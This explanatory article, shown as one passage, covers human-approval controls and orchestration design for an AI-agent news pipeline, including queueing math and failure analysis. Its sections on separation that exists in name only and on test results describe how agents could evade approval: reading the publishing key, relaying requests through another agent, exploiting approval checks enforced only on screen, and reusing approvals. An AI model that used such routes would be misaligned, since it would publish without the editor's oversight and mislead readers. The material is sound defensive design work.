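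At 10:07 a worker prepares the brief for the newsletter and finds it a few words too long. The worker cuts "what their union says are", which turns the union's claim into a statement of fact, and passes the shorter brief to the executor with the editor's approval number.

The executor hashes the text it received and gets a code beginning with e07b. This doesn't match the record, so the executor blocks the brief and returns it for review. Because it compares only hashes, it doesn't need to detect that the change altered the meaning, and it would also have blocked the brief if the worker had only removed a comma.

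These harmless blocks take up the editor's time. If one brief in ten changes after approval and the editor rereads each of them in full, that adds 1.2 reviews an hour, which take almost five of the editor's 12 spare minutes. If the screen shows only the changed words and the editor needs 20 seconds to judge them, it adds less than half a minute. Having the worker fit the text to the newsletter before the editor sees it would be better still. When the channels use different wording, the approved package should contain every version.

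The editor can change the text because an edit is one of the permitted decisions. If the editor puts the missing words back, the software records separate hashes for the text before the edit, the edit and the result. The executor then publishes only the result. Someone who looks at the record later can see what the agents wrote and what the editor changed.

This means that the editor has approved some of their own writing. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for managing the documents that agents rely on, forbids this in its governed mode. The author of a version can't publish it, even if the author is also a reviewer. A publisher with a single editor can't follow that rule for edited briefs, since there is nobody else to approve them. Separating the agents from the publishing key protects against mistakes and misuse by the agents, but protecting against the editor's own mistakes requires a second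 person.

### Retrying without publishing twice

Suppose the executor sends the approved brief to the newsletter service and the connection drops before the service responds. The service may have emailed 20,000 subscribers, or it may have received nothing. Subscribers could get the brief twice if the executor retries, or not at all if it does not retry.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the executor attaches to the request. If the service receives a second request with the same label, it returns the result of the first one instead of sending the email again. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the executor derives this label from the hash of the approval record, so every retry of the same approved action has the same label, even if the executor has restarted and lost its record of the first attempt.

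This works only if the receiving service recognises such labels. If it doesn't, the executor has to look for the brief at the destination before retrying, or ask a person. A publisher can usually check its own website this way. For a newsletter or text message there may be nothing to look up, so asking suppliers about idempotency keys before choosing one is useful.

If one approval record covers all four of the publisher's channels and the label comes only from that record, the website and the app get the same label. If both go through the same content management system, the system could treat the app's request as a repeat of the website's and ignore it. The engineers can avoid this by adding the channel's name to the label, or by creating a separate record for each channel, all pointing to the editor's one decision.

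An approval should work only once, but the executor can still retry if "once" refers to the effect and not to the attempt. It can try to send the newsletter five times under one approval, as long as subscribers get it once. Jing added the single-use rule after tests of an earlier version of his system, which blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. With the rule, the system blocked all of them.

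Conversely, the newsletter can go out without the software recording it, leaving later steps with no evidence that it was sent. In the guarded-commit design, the workflow then blocks further actions on the same target or requests a new review. For the publisher, this would delay the brief and cause the editor some confusion, but that is better than sending a second email.

### What the design leaves open

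The guarantee depends on four components behaving correctly: the transaction manager, the component that validates plans, the executor and the service that writes to the ledger. An attacker who takes over any one of them can defeat the whole design, so the publisher should keep them small and limit who can change them. Taking over an agent or the orchestrator would let an attacker stop briefs from being published, but not forge an approval, as long as the publishing key is confined.

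Each gate also has only one decision-maker, but a publisher may want both an editor and a lawyer to approve a brief that accuses a company of a crime. Bindschaedler and colleagues sketch a version of the design with several approvals but leave it for later work. They point out that it would have to deal with conflicts of interest and with reviewers who don't judge independently.

An approval can be valid and still be wrong. If the editor misses a false figure, all four conditions hold and the executor publishes the mistake. The record also shows only what the software displayed, so it won't include a phone call in which a colleague told the editor the figure was fine.

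The rules or the facts may change after the editor has decided. The guarded-commit check uses the policy version fixed at the start of the transaction, so the rules can't change partway through and the decision is easy to reconstruct later. But its four conditions don't test whether that policy is still the newest or whether the editor has since withdrawn the approval. Santos-Grueiro requires permission to be valid at the moment of the action, which is the safer rule for news. If the port authority calls at 10:30 to say that the strike is over, the editor needs to be able to stop the 11:00 newsletter.

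A check for withdrawn approvals can fail if it tests the approval and the text version separately. Suppose the editor approves version 7 of the brief. A new figure arrives and the editor approves version 8, but then doubts the figure and withdraws the second approval. If the executor checks only that the brief has a valid approval and that the text is the latest version, both checks pass, because the approval of version 7 still stands and version 8 is the latest. The executor would then publish version 8, even though its approval was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro requires a single approval to pass every test, so that software can't combine the valid parts of two approvals.

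The evidence for guarded commits is still limited. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the component that validates plans on 999 artificial plans, and it correctly accepted or rejected every one. They also reconstructed records from public data on code review, translation and writing assistance. The reconstructed records reproduced the hash of the final text wherever the data contained that text. These tests show that the records are workable, but not how well the design resists an agent that tries to get around it. Nobody has compared the design with an approval system that an organisation already uses.

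Jing tested a running system with many of the same features, including approvals tied to exact bytes. In his tests, 98.3% of attacks succeeded when agents had direct access to the computer, compared with 7.7% under the full system. Without the operating-system sandbox, 30.8% succeeded, so the approval check needed the sandbox behind it. The system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Jing designed both the system and the tests, and the tests concern computer commands, so a publisher shouldn't expect the same percentages. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) likewise found that an independent authorisation check kept unsafe actions from running in a four-agent pipeline, even when the reviewing agent's judgment had failed.

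### When separation is worth the overhead

The check itself takes almost no time compared with four minutes of an editor's attention. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, it added less than a thousandth of a second on average to an operation that took about a twentieth of a second. The main burdens are building and maintaining the executor, dealing with harmless actions that it blocks, and recovering when it fails.

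Suppose these cost the publisher $6,000 a year. At 12 briefs an hour for 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year, the agents produce 24,000 briefs, so the cost is 25 cents per brief. If a seriously wrong brief costs $500, the executor pays for itself by stopping 12 a year, or one in 2,000. A publisher can estimate its rate before building anything by comparing a few hundred published briefs with the versions the editor approved. If it finds no differences in 300 briefs, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100, so a sample of that size can't show whether the rate is below one in 2,000.

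Separation is most valuable when the action is irreversible and the agent reads material from outsiders. It also matters more when time passes between the approval and the action, because the text, the facts or the editor's mind can change in the meantime. These conditions all apply to publishing news, but not to tidying up drafts while the editor watches, where one agent can reasonably do both jobs. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their design adds little where a pipeline already saves equivalent evidence, fixes the policy version and the ledger state, records each reuse of an approval, and can trace disagreements with reviewers to the automatic rule that caused them.

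It makes sense for this publisher to let the agents propose briefs freely and give the publishing keys only to executors. This doesn't require a second agent, and an executor without a language model can't misinterpret a brief. PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026), a guide from a company that sells such software, recommends the same arrangement, in which the agent puts a proposal in a queue and stops, and a separate process acts after the approval. If the publisher uses one executor per channel, they should all write to the ledger through a single service, because Jing's system lost many records when several processes wrote at once. Losing an approval would only delay a brief, but losing the record that an approval had been used could allow the same brief to be published again.

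### Recognising separation in name only

An agent can still be able to publish alone even when a diagram shows the approver and executor in separate boxes, most often because the agent has access to the publishing key. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor restrict an agent's access to files and networks, but typically run its commands where it can access the user's own credentials. If the publishing key is in a settings file that the agents can read, they can publish without going through the executor.

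Separation is also nominal if the executor relies on the agent's word. A request marked "approved: yes" isn't evidence of approval if the agent wrote it. The executor has to fetch the record from the ledger, and the agents must not be able to write approvals there. Using a second agent as the approver can have the same weakness. According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, a person can't approve their own request, but agents can get around the rule by sending requests through one another. If the drafting agent can instruct the approving agent, the approval is not an independent decision.

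Sometimes the approval rule is enforced only on the screen. The publisher might remove the "publish" button for unapproved briefs while the publishing system still accepts direct requests. *ContextNest* avoids this by enforcing its rule in the API, so changing the screen doesn't affect it. But it also has an ungoverned mode, in which one author can write and publish in a single step. A publisher with a similar setting needs to know who can switch it on.

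An approval step may separate the approver from the agent but not from the person who made the request. In PromptQL's own product, the person who asks for an action also approves it. This keeps the agent from acting alone, but it wouldn't satisfy an accountant who wants a second person to look at a payment.

The most reliable way to find out whether the executor enforces approval is to test it on a copy of the website. The engineers can send it a brief with no approval, a brief with one changed word, a brief for the wrong page and a brief whose approval has already been used. They can also withdraw an approval just before publication, and switch off the ledger. The executor should refuse to publish in every case. Jing found four faults in his own system by running tests like these, and none by reviewing the design. One of the faults had made the system stricter than intended, so the overall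 results had looked fine. The engineers should therefore also send some properly approved briefs and confirm that the executor publishes them.

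## What it costs to route every action through one orchestrator

The publisher still has to decide how much to route through the orchestrator, even with the publishing keys in separate executors. The orchestrator could assign every report, forward every approval request and relay every approved brief to an executor. Or it could only assign the reports and leave the rest to the queue and the executors. Each extra message adds delay and model fees, and anything that depends on the orchestrator stops when it fails.

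### Measured overhead

Kim, Liu and their co-authors ran the largest comparison of agent arrangements. Their January 2026 summary covers 180 configurations, and the latest revision of the study covers 260. Each configuration is one model in one arrangement, working on one of six benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks). The study compares five arrangements, with a single agent as the baseline. In the independent arrangement, three agents work separately and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds and combines what they return. The other two are the decentralised mesh and the hybrid.

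All the systems had the same tools and a similar budget, averaging about 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per task. The single agent took 7.2 turns (rounds of reasoning and response) per task. Independent agents took 11.4, or 58% more, and the centralised system took 27.7, or 285% more. The study uses these percentages to measure coordination overhead. With the same budget, the single agent could use roughly 670 tokens per turn and the centralised system only about 170. A publisher that doesn't cap the budget would pay for the extra turns instead.

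Across all the benchmarks, the centralised system succeeded on an average of 46.3% of tasks and the single agent on 46.6%, so the extra turns did not improve the average success rate. The differences are much larger for particular kinds of task.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent's success | Change with an orchestrator | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Analysing company finances | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
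| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Routine office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the loss on Terminal-Bench is a fall from 34.4% of tasks to 27.8%. Each configuration attempted only 20 tasks on that benchmark, so this result is less certain than the ones for finance and Minecraft.

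The logs show why those two differ so much. For a question about a company, the orchestrator could assign regulatory news, official filings and the effect on operations to separate workers, then combine their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft, however, is a chain of steps. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, placed the stone and crafted the wall. The orchestrated system assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

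A news brief is more like the wall, because its steps have to happen in order. A worker can't check the names in a draft that doesn't exist yet, and it makes sense to shorten the text for the newsletter only after the checks. The publisher can work on separate briefs in parallel, because a report from Santos doesn't depend on one from Seoul. An ordinary queue can assign those two reports to different workers without using a language model.

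### Seventeen times the errors?

Kim and Liu also report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. They describe the orchestrator as a "validation bottleneck" that catches mistakes before they spread. The latest revision of the paper shows that independent agents don't produce 17 times as many wrong answers, though the figure is easy to misread that way.

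The 17.2 is a trace-level figure, which the researchers estimated from the logs of each run. It describes how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails. The task-level figure for wrong results is the share of tasks that a multi-agent system fails divided by the share that a single agent fails, and it is only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and the single agent failed 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. If one agent got 5% of the publisher's briefs wrong, that ratio would mean about 6% with independent agents. Nothing in the study supports multiplying by 17.2, which would give 86%.

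An AI orchestrator did the checking in these experiments and no person reviewed anything, so the results can't show whether a publisher should send all its drafts to one editor. They also don't apply to workers who publish separately after review, because nothing compared or checked the independent agents' outputs.

They do suggest that a model that compares several outputs catches some mistakes. Single agents lost track of facts established earlier in the task in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for the centralised system. The port authority's missing reply is roughly this kind of error. But a worker that checks drafts against the source could make the comparison without also running the pipeline.

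All the models date from 2025. The researchers later ran the web-search benchmark on three models they had held back. Orchestration raised success from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 44% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3 Flash. However, the study's formula for choosing an arrangement had selected the hybrid for all three, and it wasn't the best choice for any of them. A publisher would learn more from running 50 of its own briefs both ways.

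### Newer results

The study's best-known rule of thumb is that extra agents help when a single agent succeeds on fewer than about 45% of tasks. The loss on Terminal-Bench fits this rule poorly, at least for a centralised system. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service, following a preregistered plan. In about 7,950 simulated conversations, a model played customers who needed help with flights, online orders or phone service. A single agent handled some of the conversations, and a team of three handled the others. The team had an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up records and made every change, and an agent that advised on company policy.

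The team did worse in 12 of the 13 comparisons that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis it lost by 28 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44. Only two of the comparisons were clearly below 45%, the threshold below which the rule predicts a gain, and the team lost those by 13 and 22 points. Many of its conversations ended because it ran out of its token budget. Without a budget limit, it at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. It also did not measurably reduce the number of wrongful database changes, the benefit that would matter most for approval.

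Part of this loss arose because the orchestrator never saw the formats of the database agent's tools. Only 25% of its 2,744 orders to change something went through exactly as issued. Another 13% named a tool that didn't exist and 19% used the wrong names for inputs, and for both the system worked out what the orchestrator had meant. The rest mostly ended in a refusal or a detour. When Yang and Shi later showed the orchestrator the formats in a small trial, 13 of 18 orders went through exactly as issued, but they didn't repeat the main experiment. They also used small or inexpensive models. A better-built team would probably lose by less than 28 points.

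The publisher can learn from this flaw because its layout also has one component that gives an order and another that carries it out. Whatever writes the request to publish has to know the executor's exact format. The executor should refuse a malformed request and never repair it, since a repaired request may no longer be the one the editor approved.

Central coordination can also use very few tokens. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long programming and optimisation problems, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and budgets of up to a billion tokens. Their coordinator, the Advisor, used less than 0.6% of the tokens. In each round, ordinary software summarises the results so far and starts a fresh Advisor, which gives every worker a different experiment. Each worker then runs several trials without consulting the Advisor. In a rival system, the coordinator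 ran in one long session and used 8.4% to 10.7% of the tokens.

The assignments took few resources and helped prevent duplicate work. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, parallel workers kept building the same feature. In another system without central assignment, two agents did the same work even though one had posted a note claiming it. These problems all had automatic scoring, and most of the results come from a single run per method, so the savings might not carry over to journalism. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a study of growing teams, where structured coordination limited communication overhead.

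The two designs differ in how often other agents wait for the coordinator. In customer service, the orchestrator takes part in every exchange with the customer and orders every change. The Advisor assigns work and then leaves the other agents to do it. For the publisher, this favours an orchestrator that assigns the Santos report once over one that also relays each draft, approval and publishing request.

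### How much one orchestrator can carry

Token counts are a poor guide to delay. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), which looks back on a competition for industrial agents, found that the multi-agent tasks took the longest even though the single-agent tasks used nearly twice as many tokens on average. The two groups contained different kinds of task, so orchestration may explain only part of the gap. Still, a publisher that tracks only its model bill could miss growing delays.

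*Multi-Agent Orchestration for High-Throughput Materials Screening on a Leadership-Class System* (2026) reports that model calls and orchestration added 60 to 90 seconds to each simulation its agents ran on a supercomputer. Suppose the publisher's orchestrator also needs 90 seconds per brief and handles one brief at a time. It could then process 40 briefs an hour. One editor, at four minutes per brief, can review 15 an hour, so the orchestrator wouldn't limit output until the publisher hired a third editor.

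Adding workers doesn't raise that ceiling. The reason is Amdahl's law, an old result about parallel computers that Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, apply to agents:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / p)

Here f is the share of the work that can happen in parallel and p is the number of workers. In their example, 80% of a task can happen in parallel, and four workers finish it 2.5 times as fast as one. With unlimited workers the speedup would approach 5, because the remaining 20% still takes as long as before. If a brief takes ten minutes of agents' time and 90 seconds of that must go through the orchestrator, the parallel share is 85% and the speedup can't exceed 6.7. One agent produces six briefs an hour, so the limit is again 40 an hour.

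Zhang and colleagues went from 1 worker to 15 and cut the elapsed time by a factor of 6.6 to 7.3. Amdahl's formula gives the same speedup if about 8% or 9% of the work has to happen in sequence. This estimate is rough, since workers that finish at different times also cause waiting, but it shows that a small share of sequential work can waste half of a large team's capacity.

A publisher can raise the orchestrator's throughput limit by letting it handle several briefs at once or by replacing parts of it with ordinary code. For example, a program can choose the Portuguese desk for a report in Portuguese in a few milliseconds.

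### When the orchestrator is down

Suppose the orchestrator works 99% of the time. In a 30-day month, it is down for 7.2 of 720 hours. If the agents work day and night and produce 12 briefs an hour, about 86 briefs come out late. If they work a 40-hour week, the same rate of downtime delays about 21.

If two copies fail independently and each is down 1% of the time, both are down at once 0.01% of the time. This is about 4 minutes a month, or less than one brief.

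Independent failure is a strong assumption here. Two copies that use the same model from the same provider both stop when the provider has an outage, and two copies with the same prompt both fail on a report that the prompt can't handle. If a tenth of each copy's downtime has a cause that also takes down the other, the expected time without any orchestrator rises from 4 minutes to about 47, and about nine briefs are late. A third copy of the same kind would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining downtime comes from the shared causes. A second provider would help, as long as the publisher has tried its prompts on both models.

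Publication also depends on the model provider, the approval service and the publishing system. If each of these, like the orchestrator, works 99% of the time, all four work at once about 96% of the time, and outages block publication for about 28 hours a month. Duplicating the orchestrator would reduce this only to about 21 hours.

These figures only account for whether the server is up or down, but agents also fail while everything is up. In the materials study, 4 of 25 runs ended early because the model gave a tool invalid inputs, and the researchers had to restart them from the beginning. At that rate, the publisher would restart about two briefs an hour. The researchers used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and other models may fail less often. A publisher should still count unfinished briefs as well as server downtime, and save each completed step so that a restart doesn't repeat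 the translation.

### When the orchestrator is wrong

An outage delays briefs, but readers don't see anything false. A bad instruction can do more harm because the pipeline keeps running. Suppose someone tells the orchestrator to keep briefs under 120 words, and it passes this on to every worker. To save space, the workers start cutting attributions such as "the union said" from 12 briefs an hour. The editor may catch some of the cuts, but could mistake a fault that appears in every brief for house style.

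A second copy of the orchestrator wouldn't help, since it would give the same instruction. If both copies share one set of saved instructions, as they should for consistency, a change to those instructions reaches both at once.

The publisher can limit the damage by trying a new instruction on one worker for an hour and comparing its briefs with the others'. It should also store the instruction version with each brief. If the editor notices the missing attributions at noon, the engineers can list every brief written under that version, including those already published. Someone also needs a switch that stops all the executors, even when the orchestrator reports no problems.

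### Letting an approval wait

A pipeline can stop even when nothing has failed. Suppose the editor goes to lunch for an hour. If the program handling each brief keeps running while it waits for an answer, 12 programs pile up, each using memory and one of the system's slots for running tasks. A system with ten slots would be full after 50 minutes, and the agents would stop translating until the editor returned.

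This happened by design in versions 3.1 and 3.2 of Airflow, a widely used open-source program for scheduling tasks. Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* explains that a task under review kept its place and checked for an answer every ten seconds by default. From version 3.3, the task saves its state and gives up its place. When the reviewer answers, Airflow reschedules the task to continue in a new process.

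AWS warns that its AgentCore service terminates a session after 15 minutes if the agent stops answering health checks, which can happen when the agent does nothing but wait for a reviewer. To avoid this, the developer has to put the wait in a separate thread or outside the agent.

The remedy is basically the same everywhere. Before asking the editor, the software saves the draft, the source and the current step somewhere outside the orchestrator. It creates a code, which AWS calls a task token, to identify the paused work, and then stops running. The editor's decision comes back with the code, and any working copy of the orchestrator or workflow program can load the saved state and continue. If the orchestrator crashes at 10:15, the request the editor received at 10:00 is still valid.

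A saved request can wait for months, so it also needs an expiry time. If an expense claim is still waiting, Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after a day. A news publisher might remind the editor after 15 minutes and block the action if the request is still unanswered after two hours.

The software also has to recheck the text, the facts and the approval when the work resumes. Cloudflare's expense example validates the claim before the wait, then processes the same saved data without rechecking. Skipping the recheck may be fine for a taxi receipt, but it isn't for news.

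### How five frameworks handle the wait

Two of the frameworks leave more to the developer. As in Layout A, an application built with OpenAI's toolkit has to store the paused run itself. LangChain's LangGraph saves a checkpoint when an agent's code triggers an interrupt, and resumes when the application sends an answer with the same thread identifier.

| Framework | Where the paused work is | What resumes it | If nobody answers | Where a worker's request appears |
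|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Step Functions | In the workflow service | The approval application returns the task token | The developer's error path escalates or blocks | In the approval application |
| Cloudflare Workflows | In the paused workflow | An agent passes on the decision | The developer's code escalates or rejects after a set time | In a list that the agent keeps |
| Airflow 3.3 and later | In Airflow's own storage | The reviewer's answer | The task fails after a set time | On the task's page and a shared list of required actions |
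| LangGraph | In a checkpoint store that the developer chooses | The application sends an answer for the same thread | The developer has to set a limit | In the outermost graph |
| OpenAI's toolkit | In a saved run that the application stores | The application resumes the run | The developer has to set a limit | In the outermost run |

The last column matters when agents are nested, for example when the orchestrator calls a newsletter worker, which calls another worker to send the email. In LangGraph, as in OpenAI's toolkit, the innermost worker's approval request travels up to the outermost run, so the whole chain of agents has to resume before the email can go out. With Step Functions, the request goes straight to the approval application by queue, email or web call. The reviewer works in that application, which holds the credentials for returning the decision, so no agent has to relay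 the request or the decision.

When LangGraph pauses a step for approval, it restarts that step from the beginning after the editor answers. If a worker sends subscribers an alert and then asks for approval in the same step, the alert goes out twice. Developers avoid this by putting the approval request in its own step.

In Airflow, a rejection counts as a failed task. If the publisher has set Airflow to retry failed tasks, the agent writes a new first draft and the editor has to review a story they already rejected. The shared list of required actions has an approve button but doesn't show the agent's text, which appears only in the chat window on the task's page, so an editor clearing the list could approve a brief without having seen it. If the engineers update the workers before the server that receives the answers, tasks pause in the new way and the old server software can't resume them.

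On the other hand, Airflow has a useful check for repeated work. In its durable mode, it stores a hash of the draft with the editor's request for changes. If the task fails and runs again, Airflow applies the request only if the new draft is identical to the one the editor read. Otherwise it prompts the editor again. The other frameworks leave such checks to the developer, so the executor still has to check the approval record itself, whichever framework the publisher chooses.

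### Depending less on the orchestrator

The most direct remedy is to run more than one orchestrator. AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration* recommends a redundant control plane, its term for the software that coordinates the agents, and warns against keeping the state of the work only in that software's memory. A crash would then lose track of every brief in progress, and a second copy would have nothing to take over. Zhang and colleagues' design avoids this problem because each Advisor starts from saved results and carries nothing in its own conversation. The copies also need a rule that only one may claim a report, or both will assign the Santos strike and the editor will get two briefs about it. AWS adds that teams often set up a fallback without testing it and discover the gaps during a real failure.

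The publisher can also take the orchestrator out of the path between approval and publication. Each of the four executors would check the approval record directly, under the same policy. If the orchestrator failed at 10:07, a brief approved at 10:06 would still go out.

Splitting the execution doesn't reduce the number of delayed publications. One executor for all the channels, down 1% of the time, would delay about 346 of the month's 34,560 publications. Four executors, each down 1% of the time, would delay the same number. But when the single executor fails, every channel stops at once, whereas with four, the website can still publish a story while the newsletter is down. However, with four executors, at least one channel is down for 28 hours a month, so the engineers have more small repairs to make.

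The executors also depend on the ledger for approval records and the current policy, and the ledger can fail too. If they stop publishing whenever they can't reach it, an outage stops all four. They could keep a local copy of recent approvals, but might then publish a brief after the editor has withdrawn it. Letting the copy expire after five minutes is a reasonable compromise for routine briefs. The publisher can keep working through a short network fault, and a withdrawal takes effect within five minutes. For a brief that accuses someone of a crime, the executors should always check the ledger before publishing. A ledger is easier to keep running than an orchestrator because it only stores and returns records and doesn't depend on a model provider.

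For low-risk actions, workers can skip the orchestrator. Suppose each brief involves 20 tool calls, of which 16 read pages or save drafts and four publish. At 12 briefs an hour, the orchestrator handles 240 calls an hour if every call goes through it. If workers read and save directly, under fixed rules, it handles 48. If the executors also take approved briefs straight from the queue, it handles none and only assigns reports. The direct route has to stay narrow, so that a worker that can save drafts can't also use it to change a live page.

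AWS takes this furthest with what it calls an arbiter, which steps in only when agents conflict. The publisher's workers would take reports from the queue on their own, and the arbiter would act if two of them had started on reports of the same strike from different news agencies. AWS also recommends that agents be able to finish work in progress during a short outage. If the orchestrator went down for 20 minutes, workers could complete their current drafts, the editor could keep reviewing and the executors could keep publishing. Only new assignments would wait, and if four drafts were already in the queue, the editor would have enough to read until the orchestrator came back.

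For this publisher, direct routes and independent executors are worth setting up before a second orchestrator. They keep approved briefs moving whenever the orchestrator fails, even if the failure would have taken down both copies. Once the state is stored outside the orchestrator, the publisher may not need a permanent second copy. If a program detects the failure and starts a new orchestrator within two minutes, new assignments would be delayed by less time than the editor spends on one brief.

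## Sizing the review queue

The editor is slower than the orchestrator, so how soon a brief reaches readers depends mostly on how long it waits for review. Although the editor has 12 spare minutes an hour and a review takes four minutes, the average brief will take about 20 minutes to get through review, including the wait. With two more briefs an hour, it would take an hour.

### How long a brief waits

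The arrival rate is the number of briefs that enter the queue per hour, here 12. The service rate is the number the editor can review in an hour of uninterrupted work, here 15. The arrival rate divided by the service rate gives utilisation, the share of reviewers' available time that arriving work takes up, which is 80%. For a queue with one reviewer, the average turnaround from entering the queue to the editor's decision is:

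W = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

If 12 briefs arrive an hour and the reviewer can handle 15, a brief takes on average 1 / (15 − 12) hours, or 20 minutes, to get through review. It spends 16 of those minutes waiting and four under review.

| Briefs an hour | Utilisation | Average turnaround | Average number in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 9 minutes | 1.1 |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 4 |
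| 13 | 87% | 30 minutes | 6.5 |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes | 14 |
| 15 | 100% | No stable value | Keeps growing |

The last column comes from Little's law, by which the average number of briefs in the queue, including the one under review, equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average turnaround. The law holds for almost any queue that isn't growing, so the publisher can use it to work out the average turnaround without timing anything. If the editor's list shows 14 briefs on average and 12 arrive an hour, the average turnaround is 70 minutes.

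At 15 briefs an hour, the editor could just keep up if one arrived exactly every four minutes. But briefs arrive irregularly. When none comes for ten minutes, the editor loses that time and has no spare capacity later to make up for it, so the backlog tends to grow.

The formula for W assumes that one editor takes the briefs in order, that they arrive at random and independently, and that the rates stay the same for a long time. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which many reviews are short and a few take several times the average. No newsroom fits these assumptions exactly, so the formula is better for comparing staffing plans than for promising a publication time.

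Under the same assumptions, the share of briefs that take longer than a time t is e^(−t/W). At 12 briefs an hour, 5% take more than an hour, or about one every 100 minutes. A publisher with an 11:00 newsletter should plan around this figure as well as the average.

Small additions to the editor's work can lengthen turnaround more than expected. If the editor had to reread one brief in ten because it changed after approval, the arrival rate would rise to 13.2 and the average turnaround would rise from 20 minutes to 33.

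### Slow reviews, bursts and absences

Review times also matter for how much they vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review starts:

wait = utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time

Here c² measures how much review times vary, and equals their variance divided by the square of their average. The simple formula for W corresponds to c² = 1, which gives the publisher a wait of 4 × 1 × 4 = 16 minutes. If every review took exactly four minutes, c² would be zero and the wait would halve to eight minutes. Suppose instead that 98% of reviews take three minutes and 2% take 53, because the editor has to reach the port authority or a lawyer. The average is still four minutes, but the wait rises to 32.

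This is a reason to take slow cases out of the main queue. If the editor sets aside a brief that needs a phone call, the easier ones don't have to wait for it.

Bartolucci and Vivo focus mainly on a related effect they call the variance wedge. An AI tool can lower the average time a person spends on each task and still lengthen the queue, because some errors get past review and return as long corrections. Suppose a tool that highlights names and figures cuts every review from exactly four minutes to exactly three, but one brief in 100 then needs an hour of correction. The editor's average time per brief falls to 3.6 minutes, but the average wait rises from 8 minutes to 17. Like their model, this example counts the correction as part of the original review, though a newsroom might be able to schedule it for a quieter hour.

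Agents make arrivals less even. An orchestrator that starts four workers together often gets four drafts back together, and after an outage at the model provider, all the delayed work arrives at once. If the 12 briefs an hour come in groups of four at random moments, the average turnaround is 50 minutes instead of 20, because briefs wait for others in their own group and the group may arrive while the editor is still working through the previous one. The publisher can start the workers a few minutes apart when the stories aren't urgent, but it can't control when news breaks.

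Absences have the longest effect. If the editor is away for two hours, 24 briefs pile up. The editor then reviews 15 an hour while 12 more arrive, so the backlog shrinks by three an hour and takes about eight hours to clear. A two-hour meeting at 10:00 would slow turnaround until 20:00. If a second editor helped, the two could review 30 an hour and clear the backlog in 80 minutes.

The backlog can also be calculated in minutes of review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for limiting how much AI output enters human review, computes the backlog at the end of each period as the old backlog plus newly admitted work minus the reviewers' capacity, or zero if the result is negative. The publisher's 24 briefs take 96 minutes to review. Each hour adds 48 minutes of review and the editor can do 60, so the backlog falls by 12 minutes an hour.

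In an eight-hour day, 96 briefs arrive and need 6.4 hours of review, which leaves the editor 96 minutes for lunch, meetings and everything else. An hour for lunch already brings utilisation to 91%, so the publisher should calculate utilisation from the time the editor is available, not from the length of the shift.

### One shared queue or one for each editor

Suppose the publisher grows to 24 briefs an hour, half from Portuguese and half from Korean, and hires a second editor. If each editor has a separate queue, each receives 12 briefs an hour and the average turnaround stays at 20 minutes. If they share one queue and whoever is free takes the next brief, the average falls to about 11 minutes. The editors do the same amount of work in both cases, but with a shared queue neither sits idle while briefs wait for the other.

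For these two cases, the formulas are:

separate queues: W = review time / (1 − utilisation)

two editors sharing a queue: W = review time / (1 − utilisation²)

With four-minute reviews and 80% utilisation, these give 4 / 0.2 = 20 minutes and 4 / 0.36 = 11 minutes.

The comparison assumes that both editors review briefs in either language equally fast. But in a shared queue, half of each editor's briefs are in the other language. If those take five minutes instead of four, the average review takes 4.5 minutes and utilisation rises to 90%. The average turnaround is then 4.5 / 0.19, or about 24 minutes, which is longer than with two separate queues.

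How much slower the reviews can become before this happens depends on how busy the editors are.

| Utilisation with separate queues | Turnaround, separate | Turnaround, shared at the same speed | Rise in average review time that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 minutes | 5 minutes | 24% |
| 70% | 13 minutes | 8 minutes | 15% |
| 80% | 20 minutes | 11 minutes | 10% |
| 90% | 40 minutes | 21 minutes | 5% |

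The last column is always about half of the editors' spare time. At 80% utilisation, 20% of their time is spare, so two editors should share a queue only if sharing lengthens the average review by less than about 10%.

The rule applies to desks with equal loads. If the Portuguese desk gets 14 briefs an hour and the Korean desk gets 10, briefs in separate queues take 60 minutes at the Portuguese desk and 12 at the Korean desk, an average of 40 minutes across all briefs. A shared queue would be faster even if each review took 4.5 minutes. Very uneven loads are common in news, because a strike or an election keeps one language's desk busy for days.

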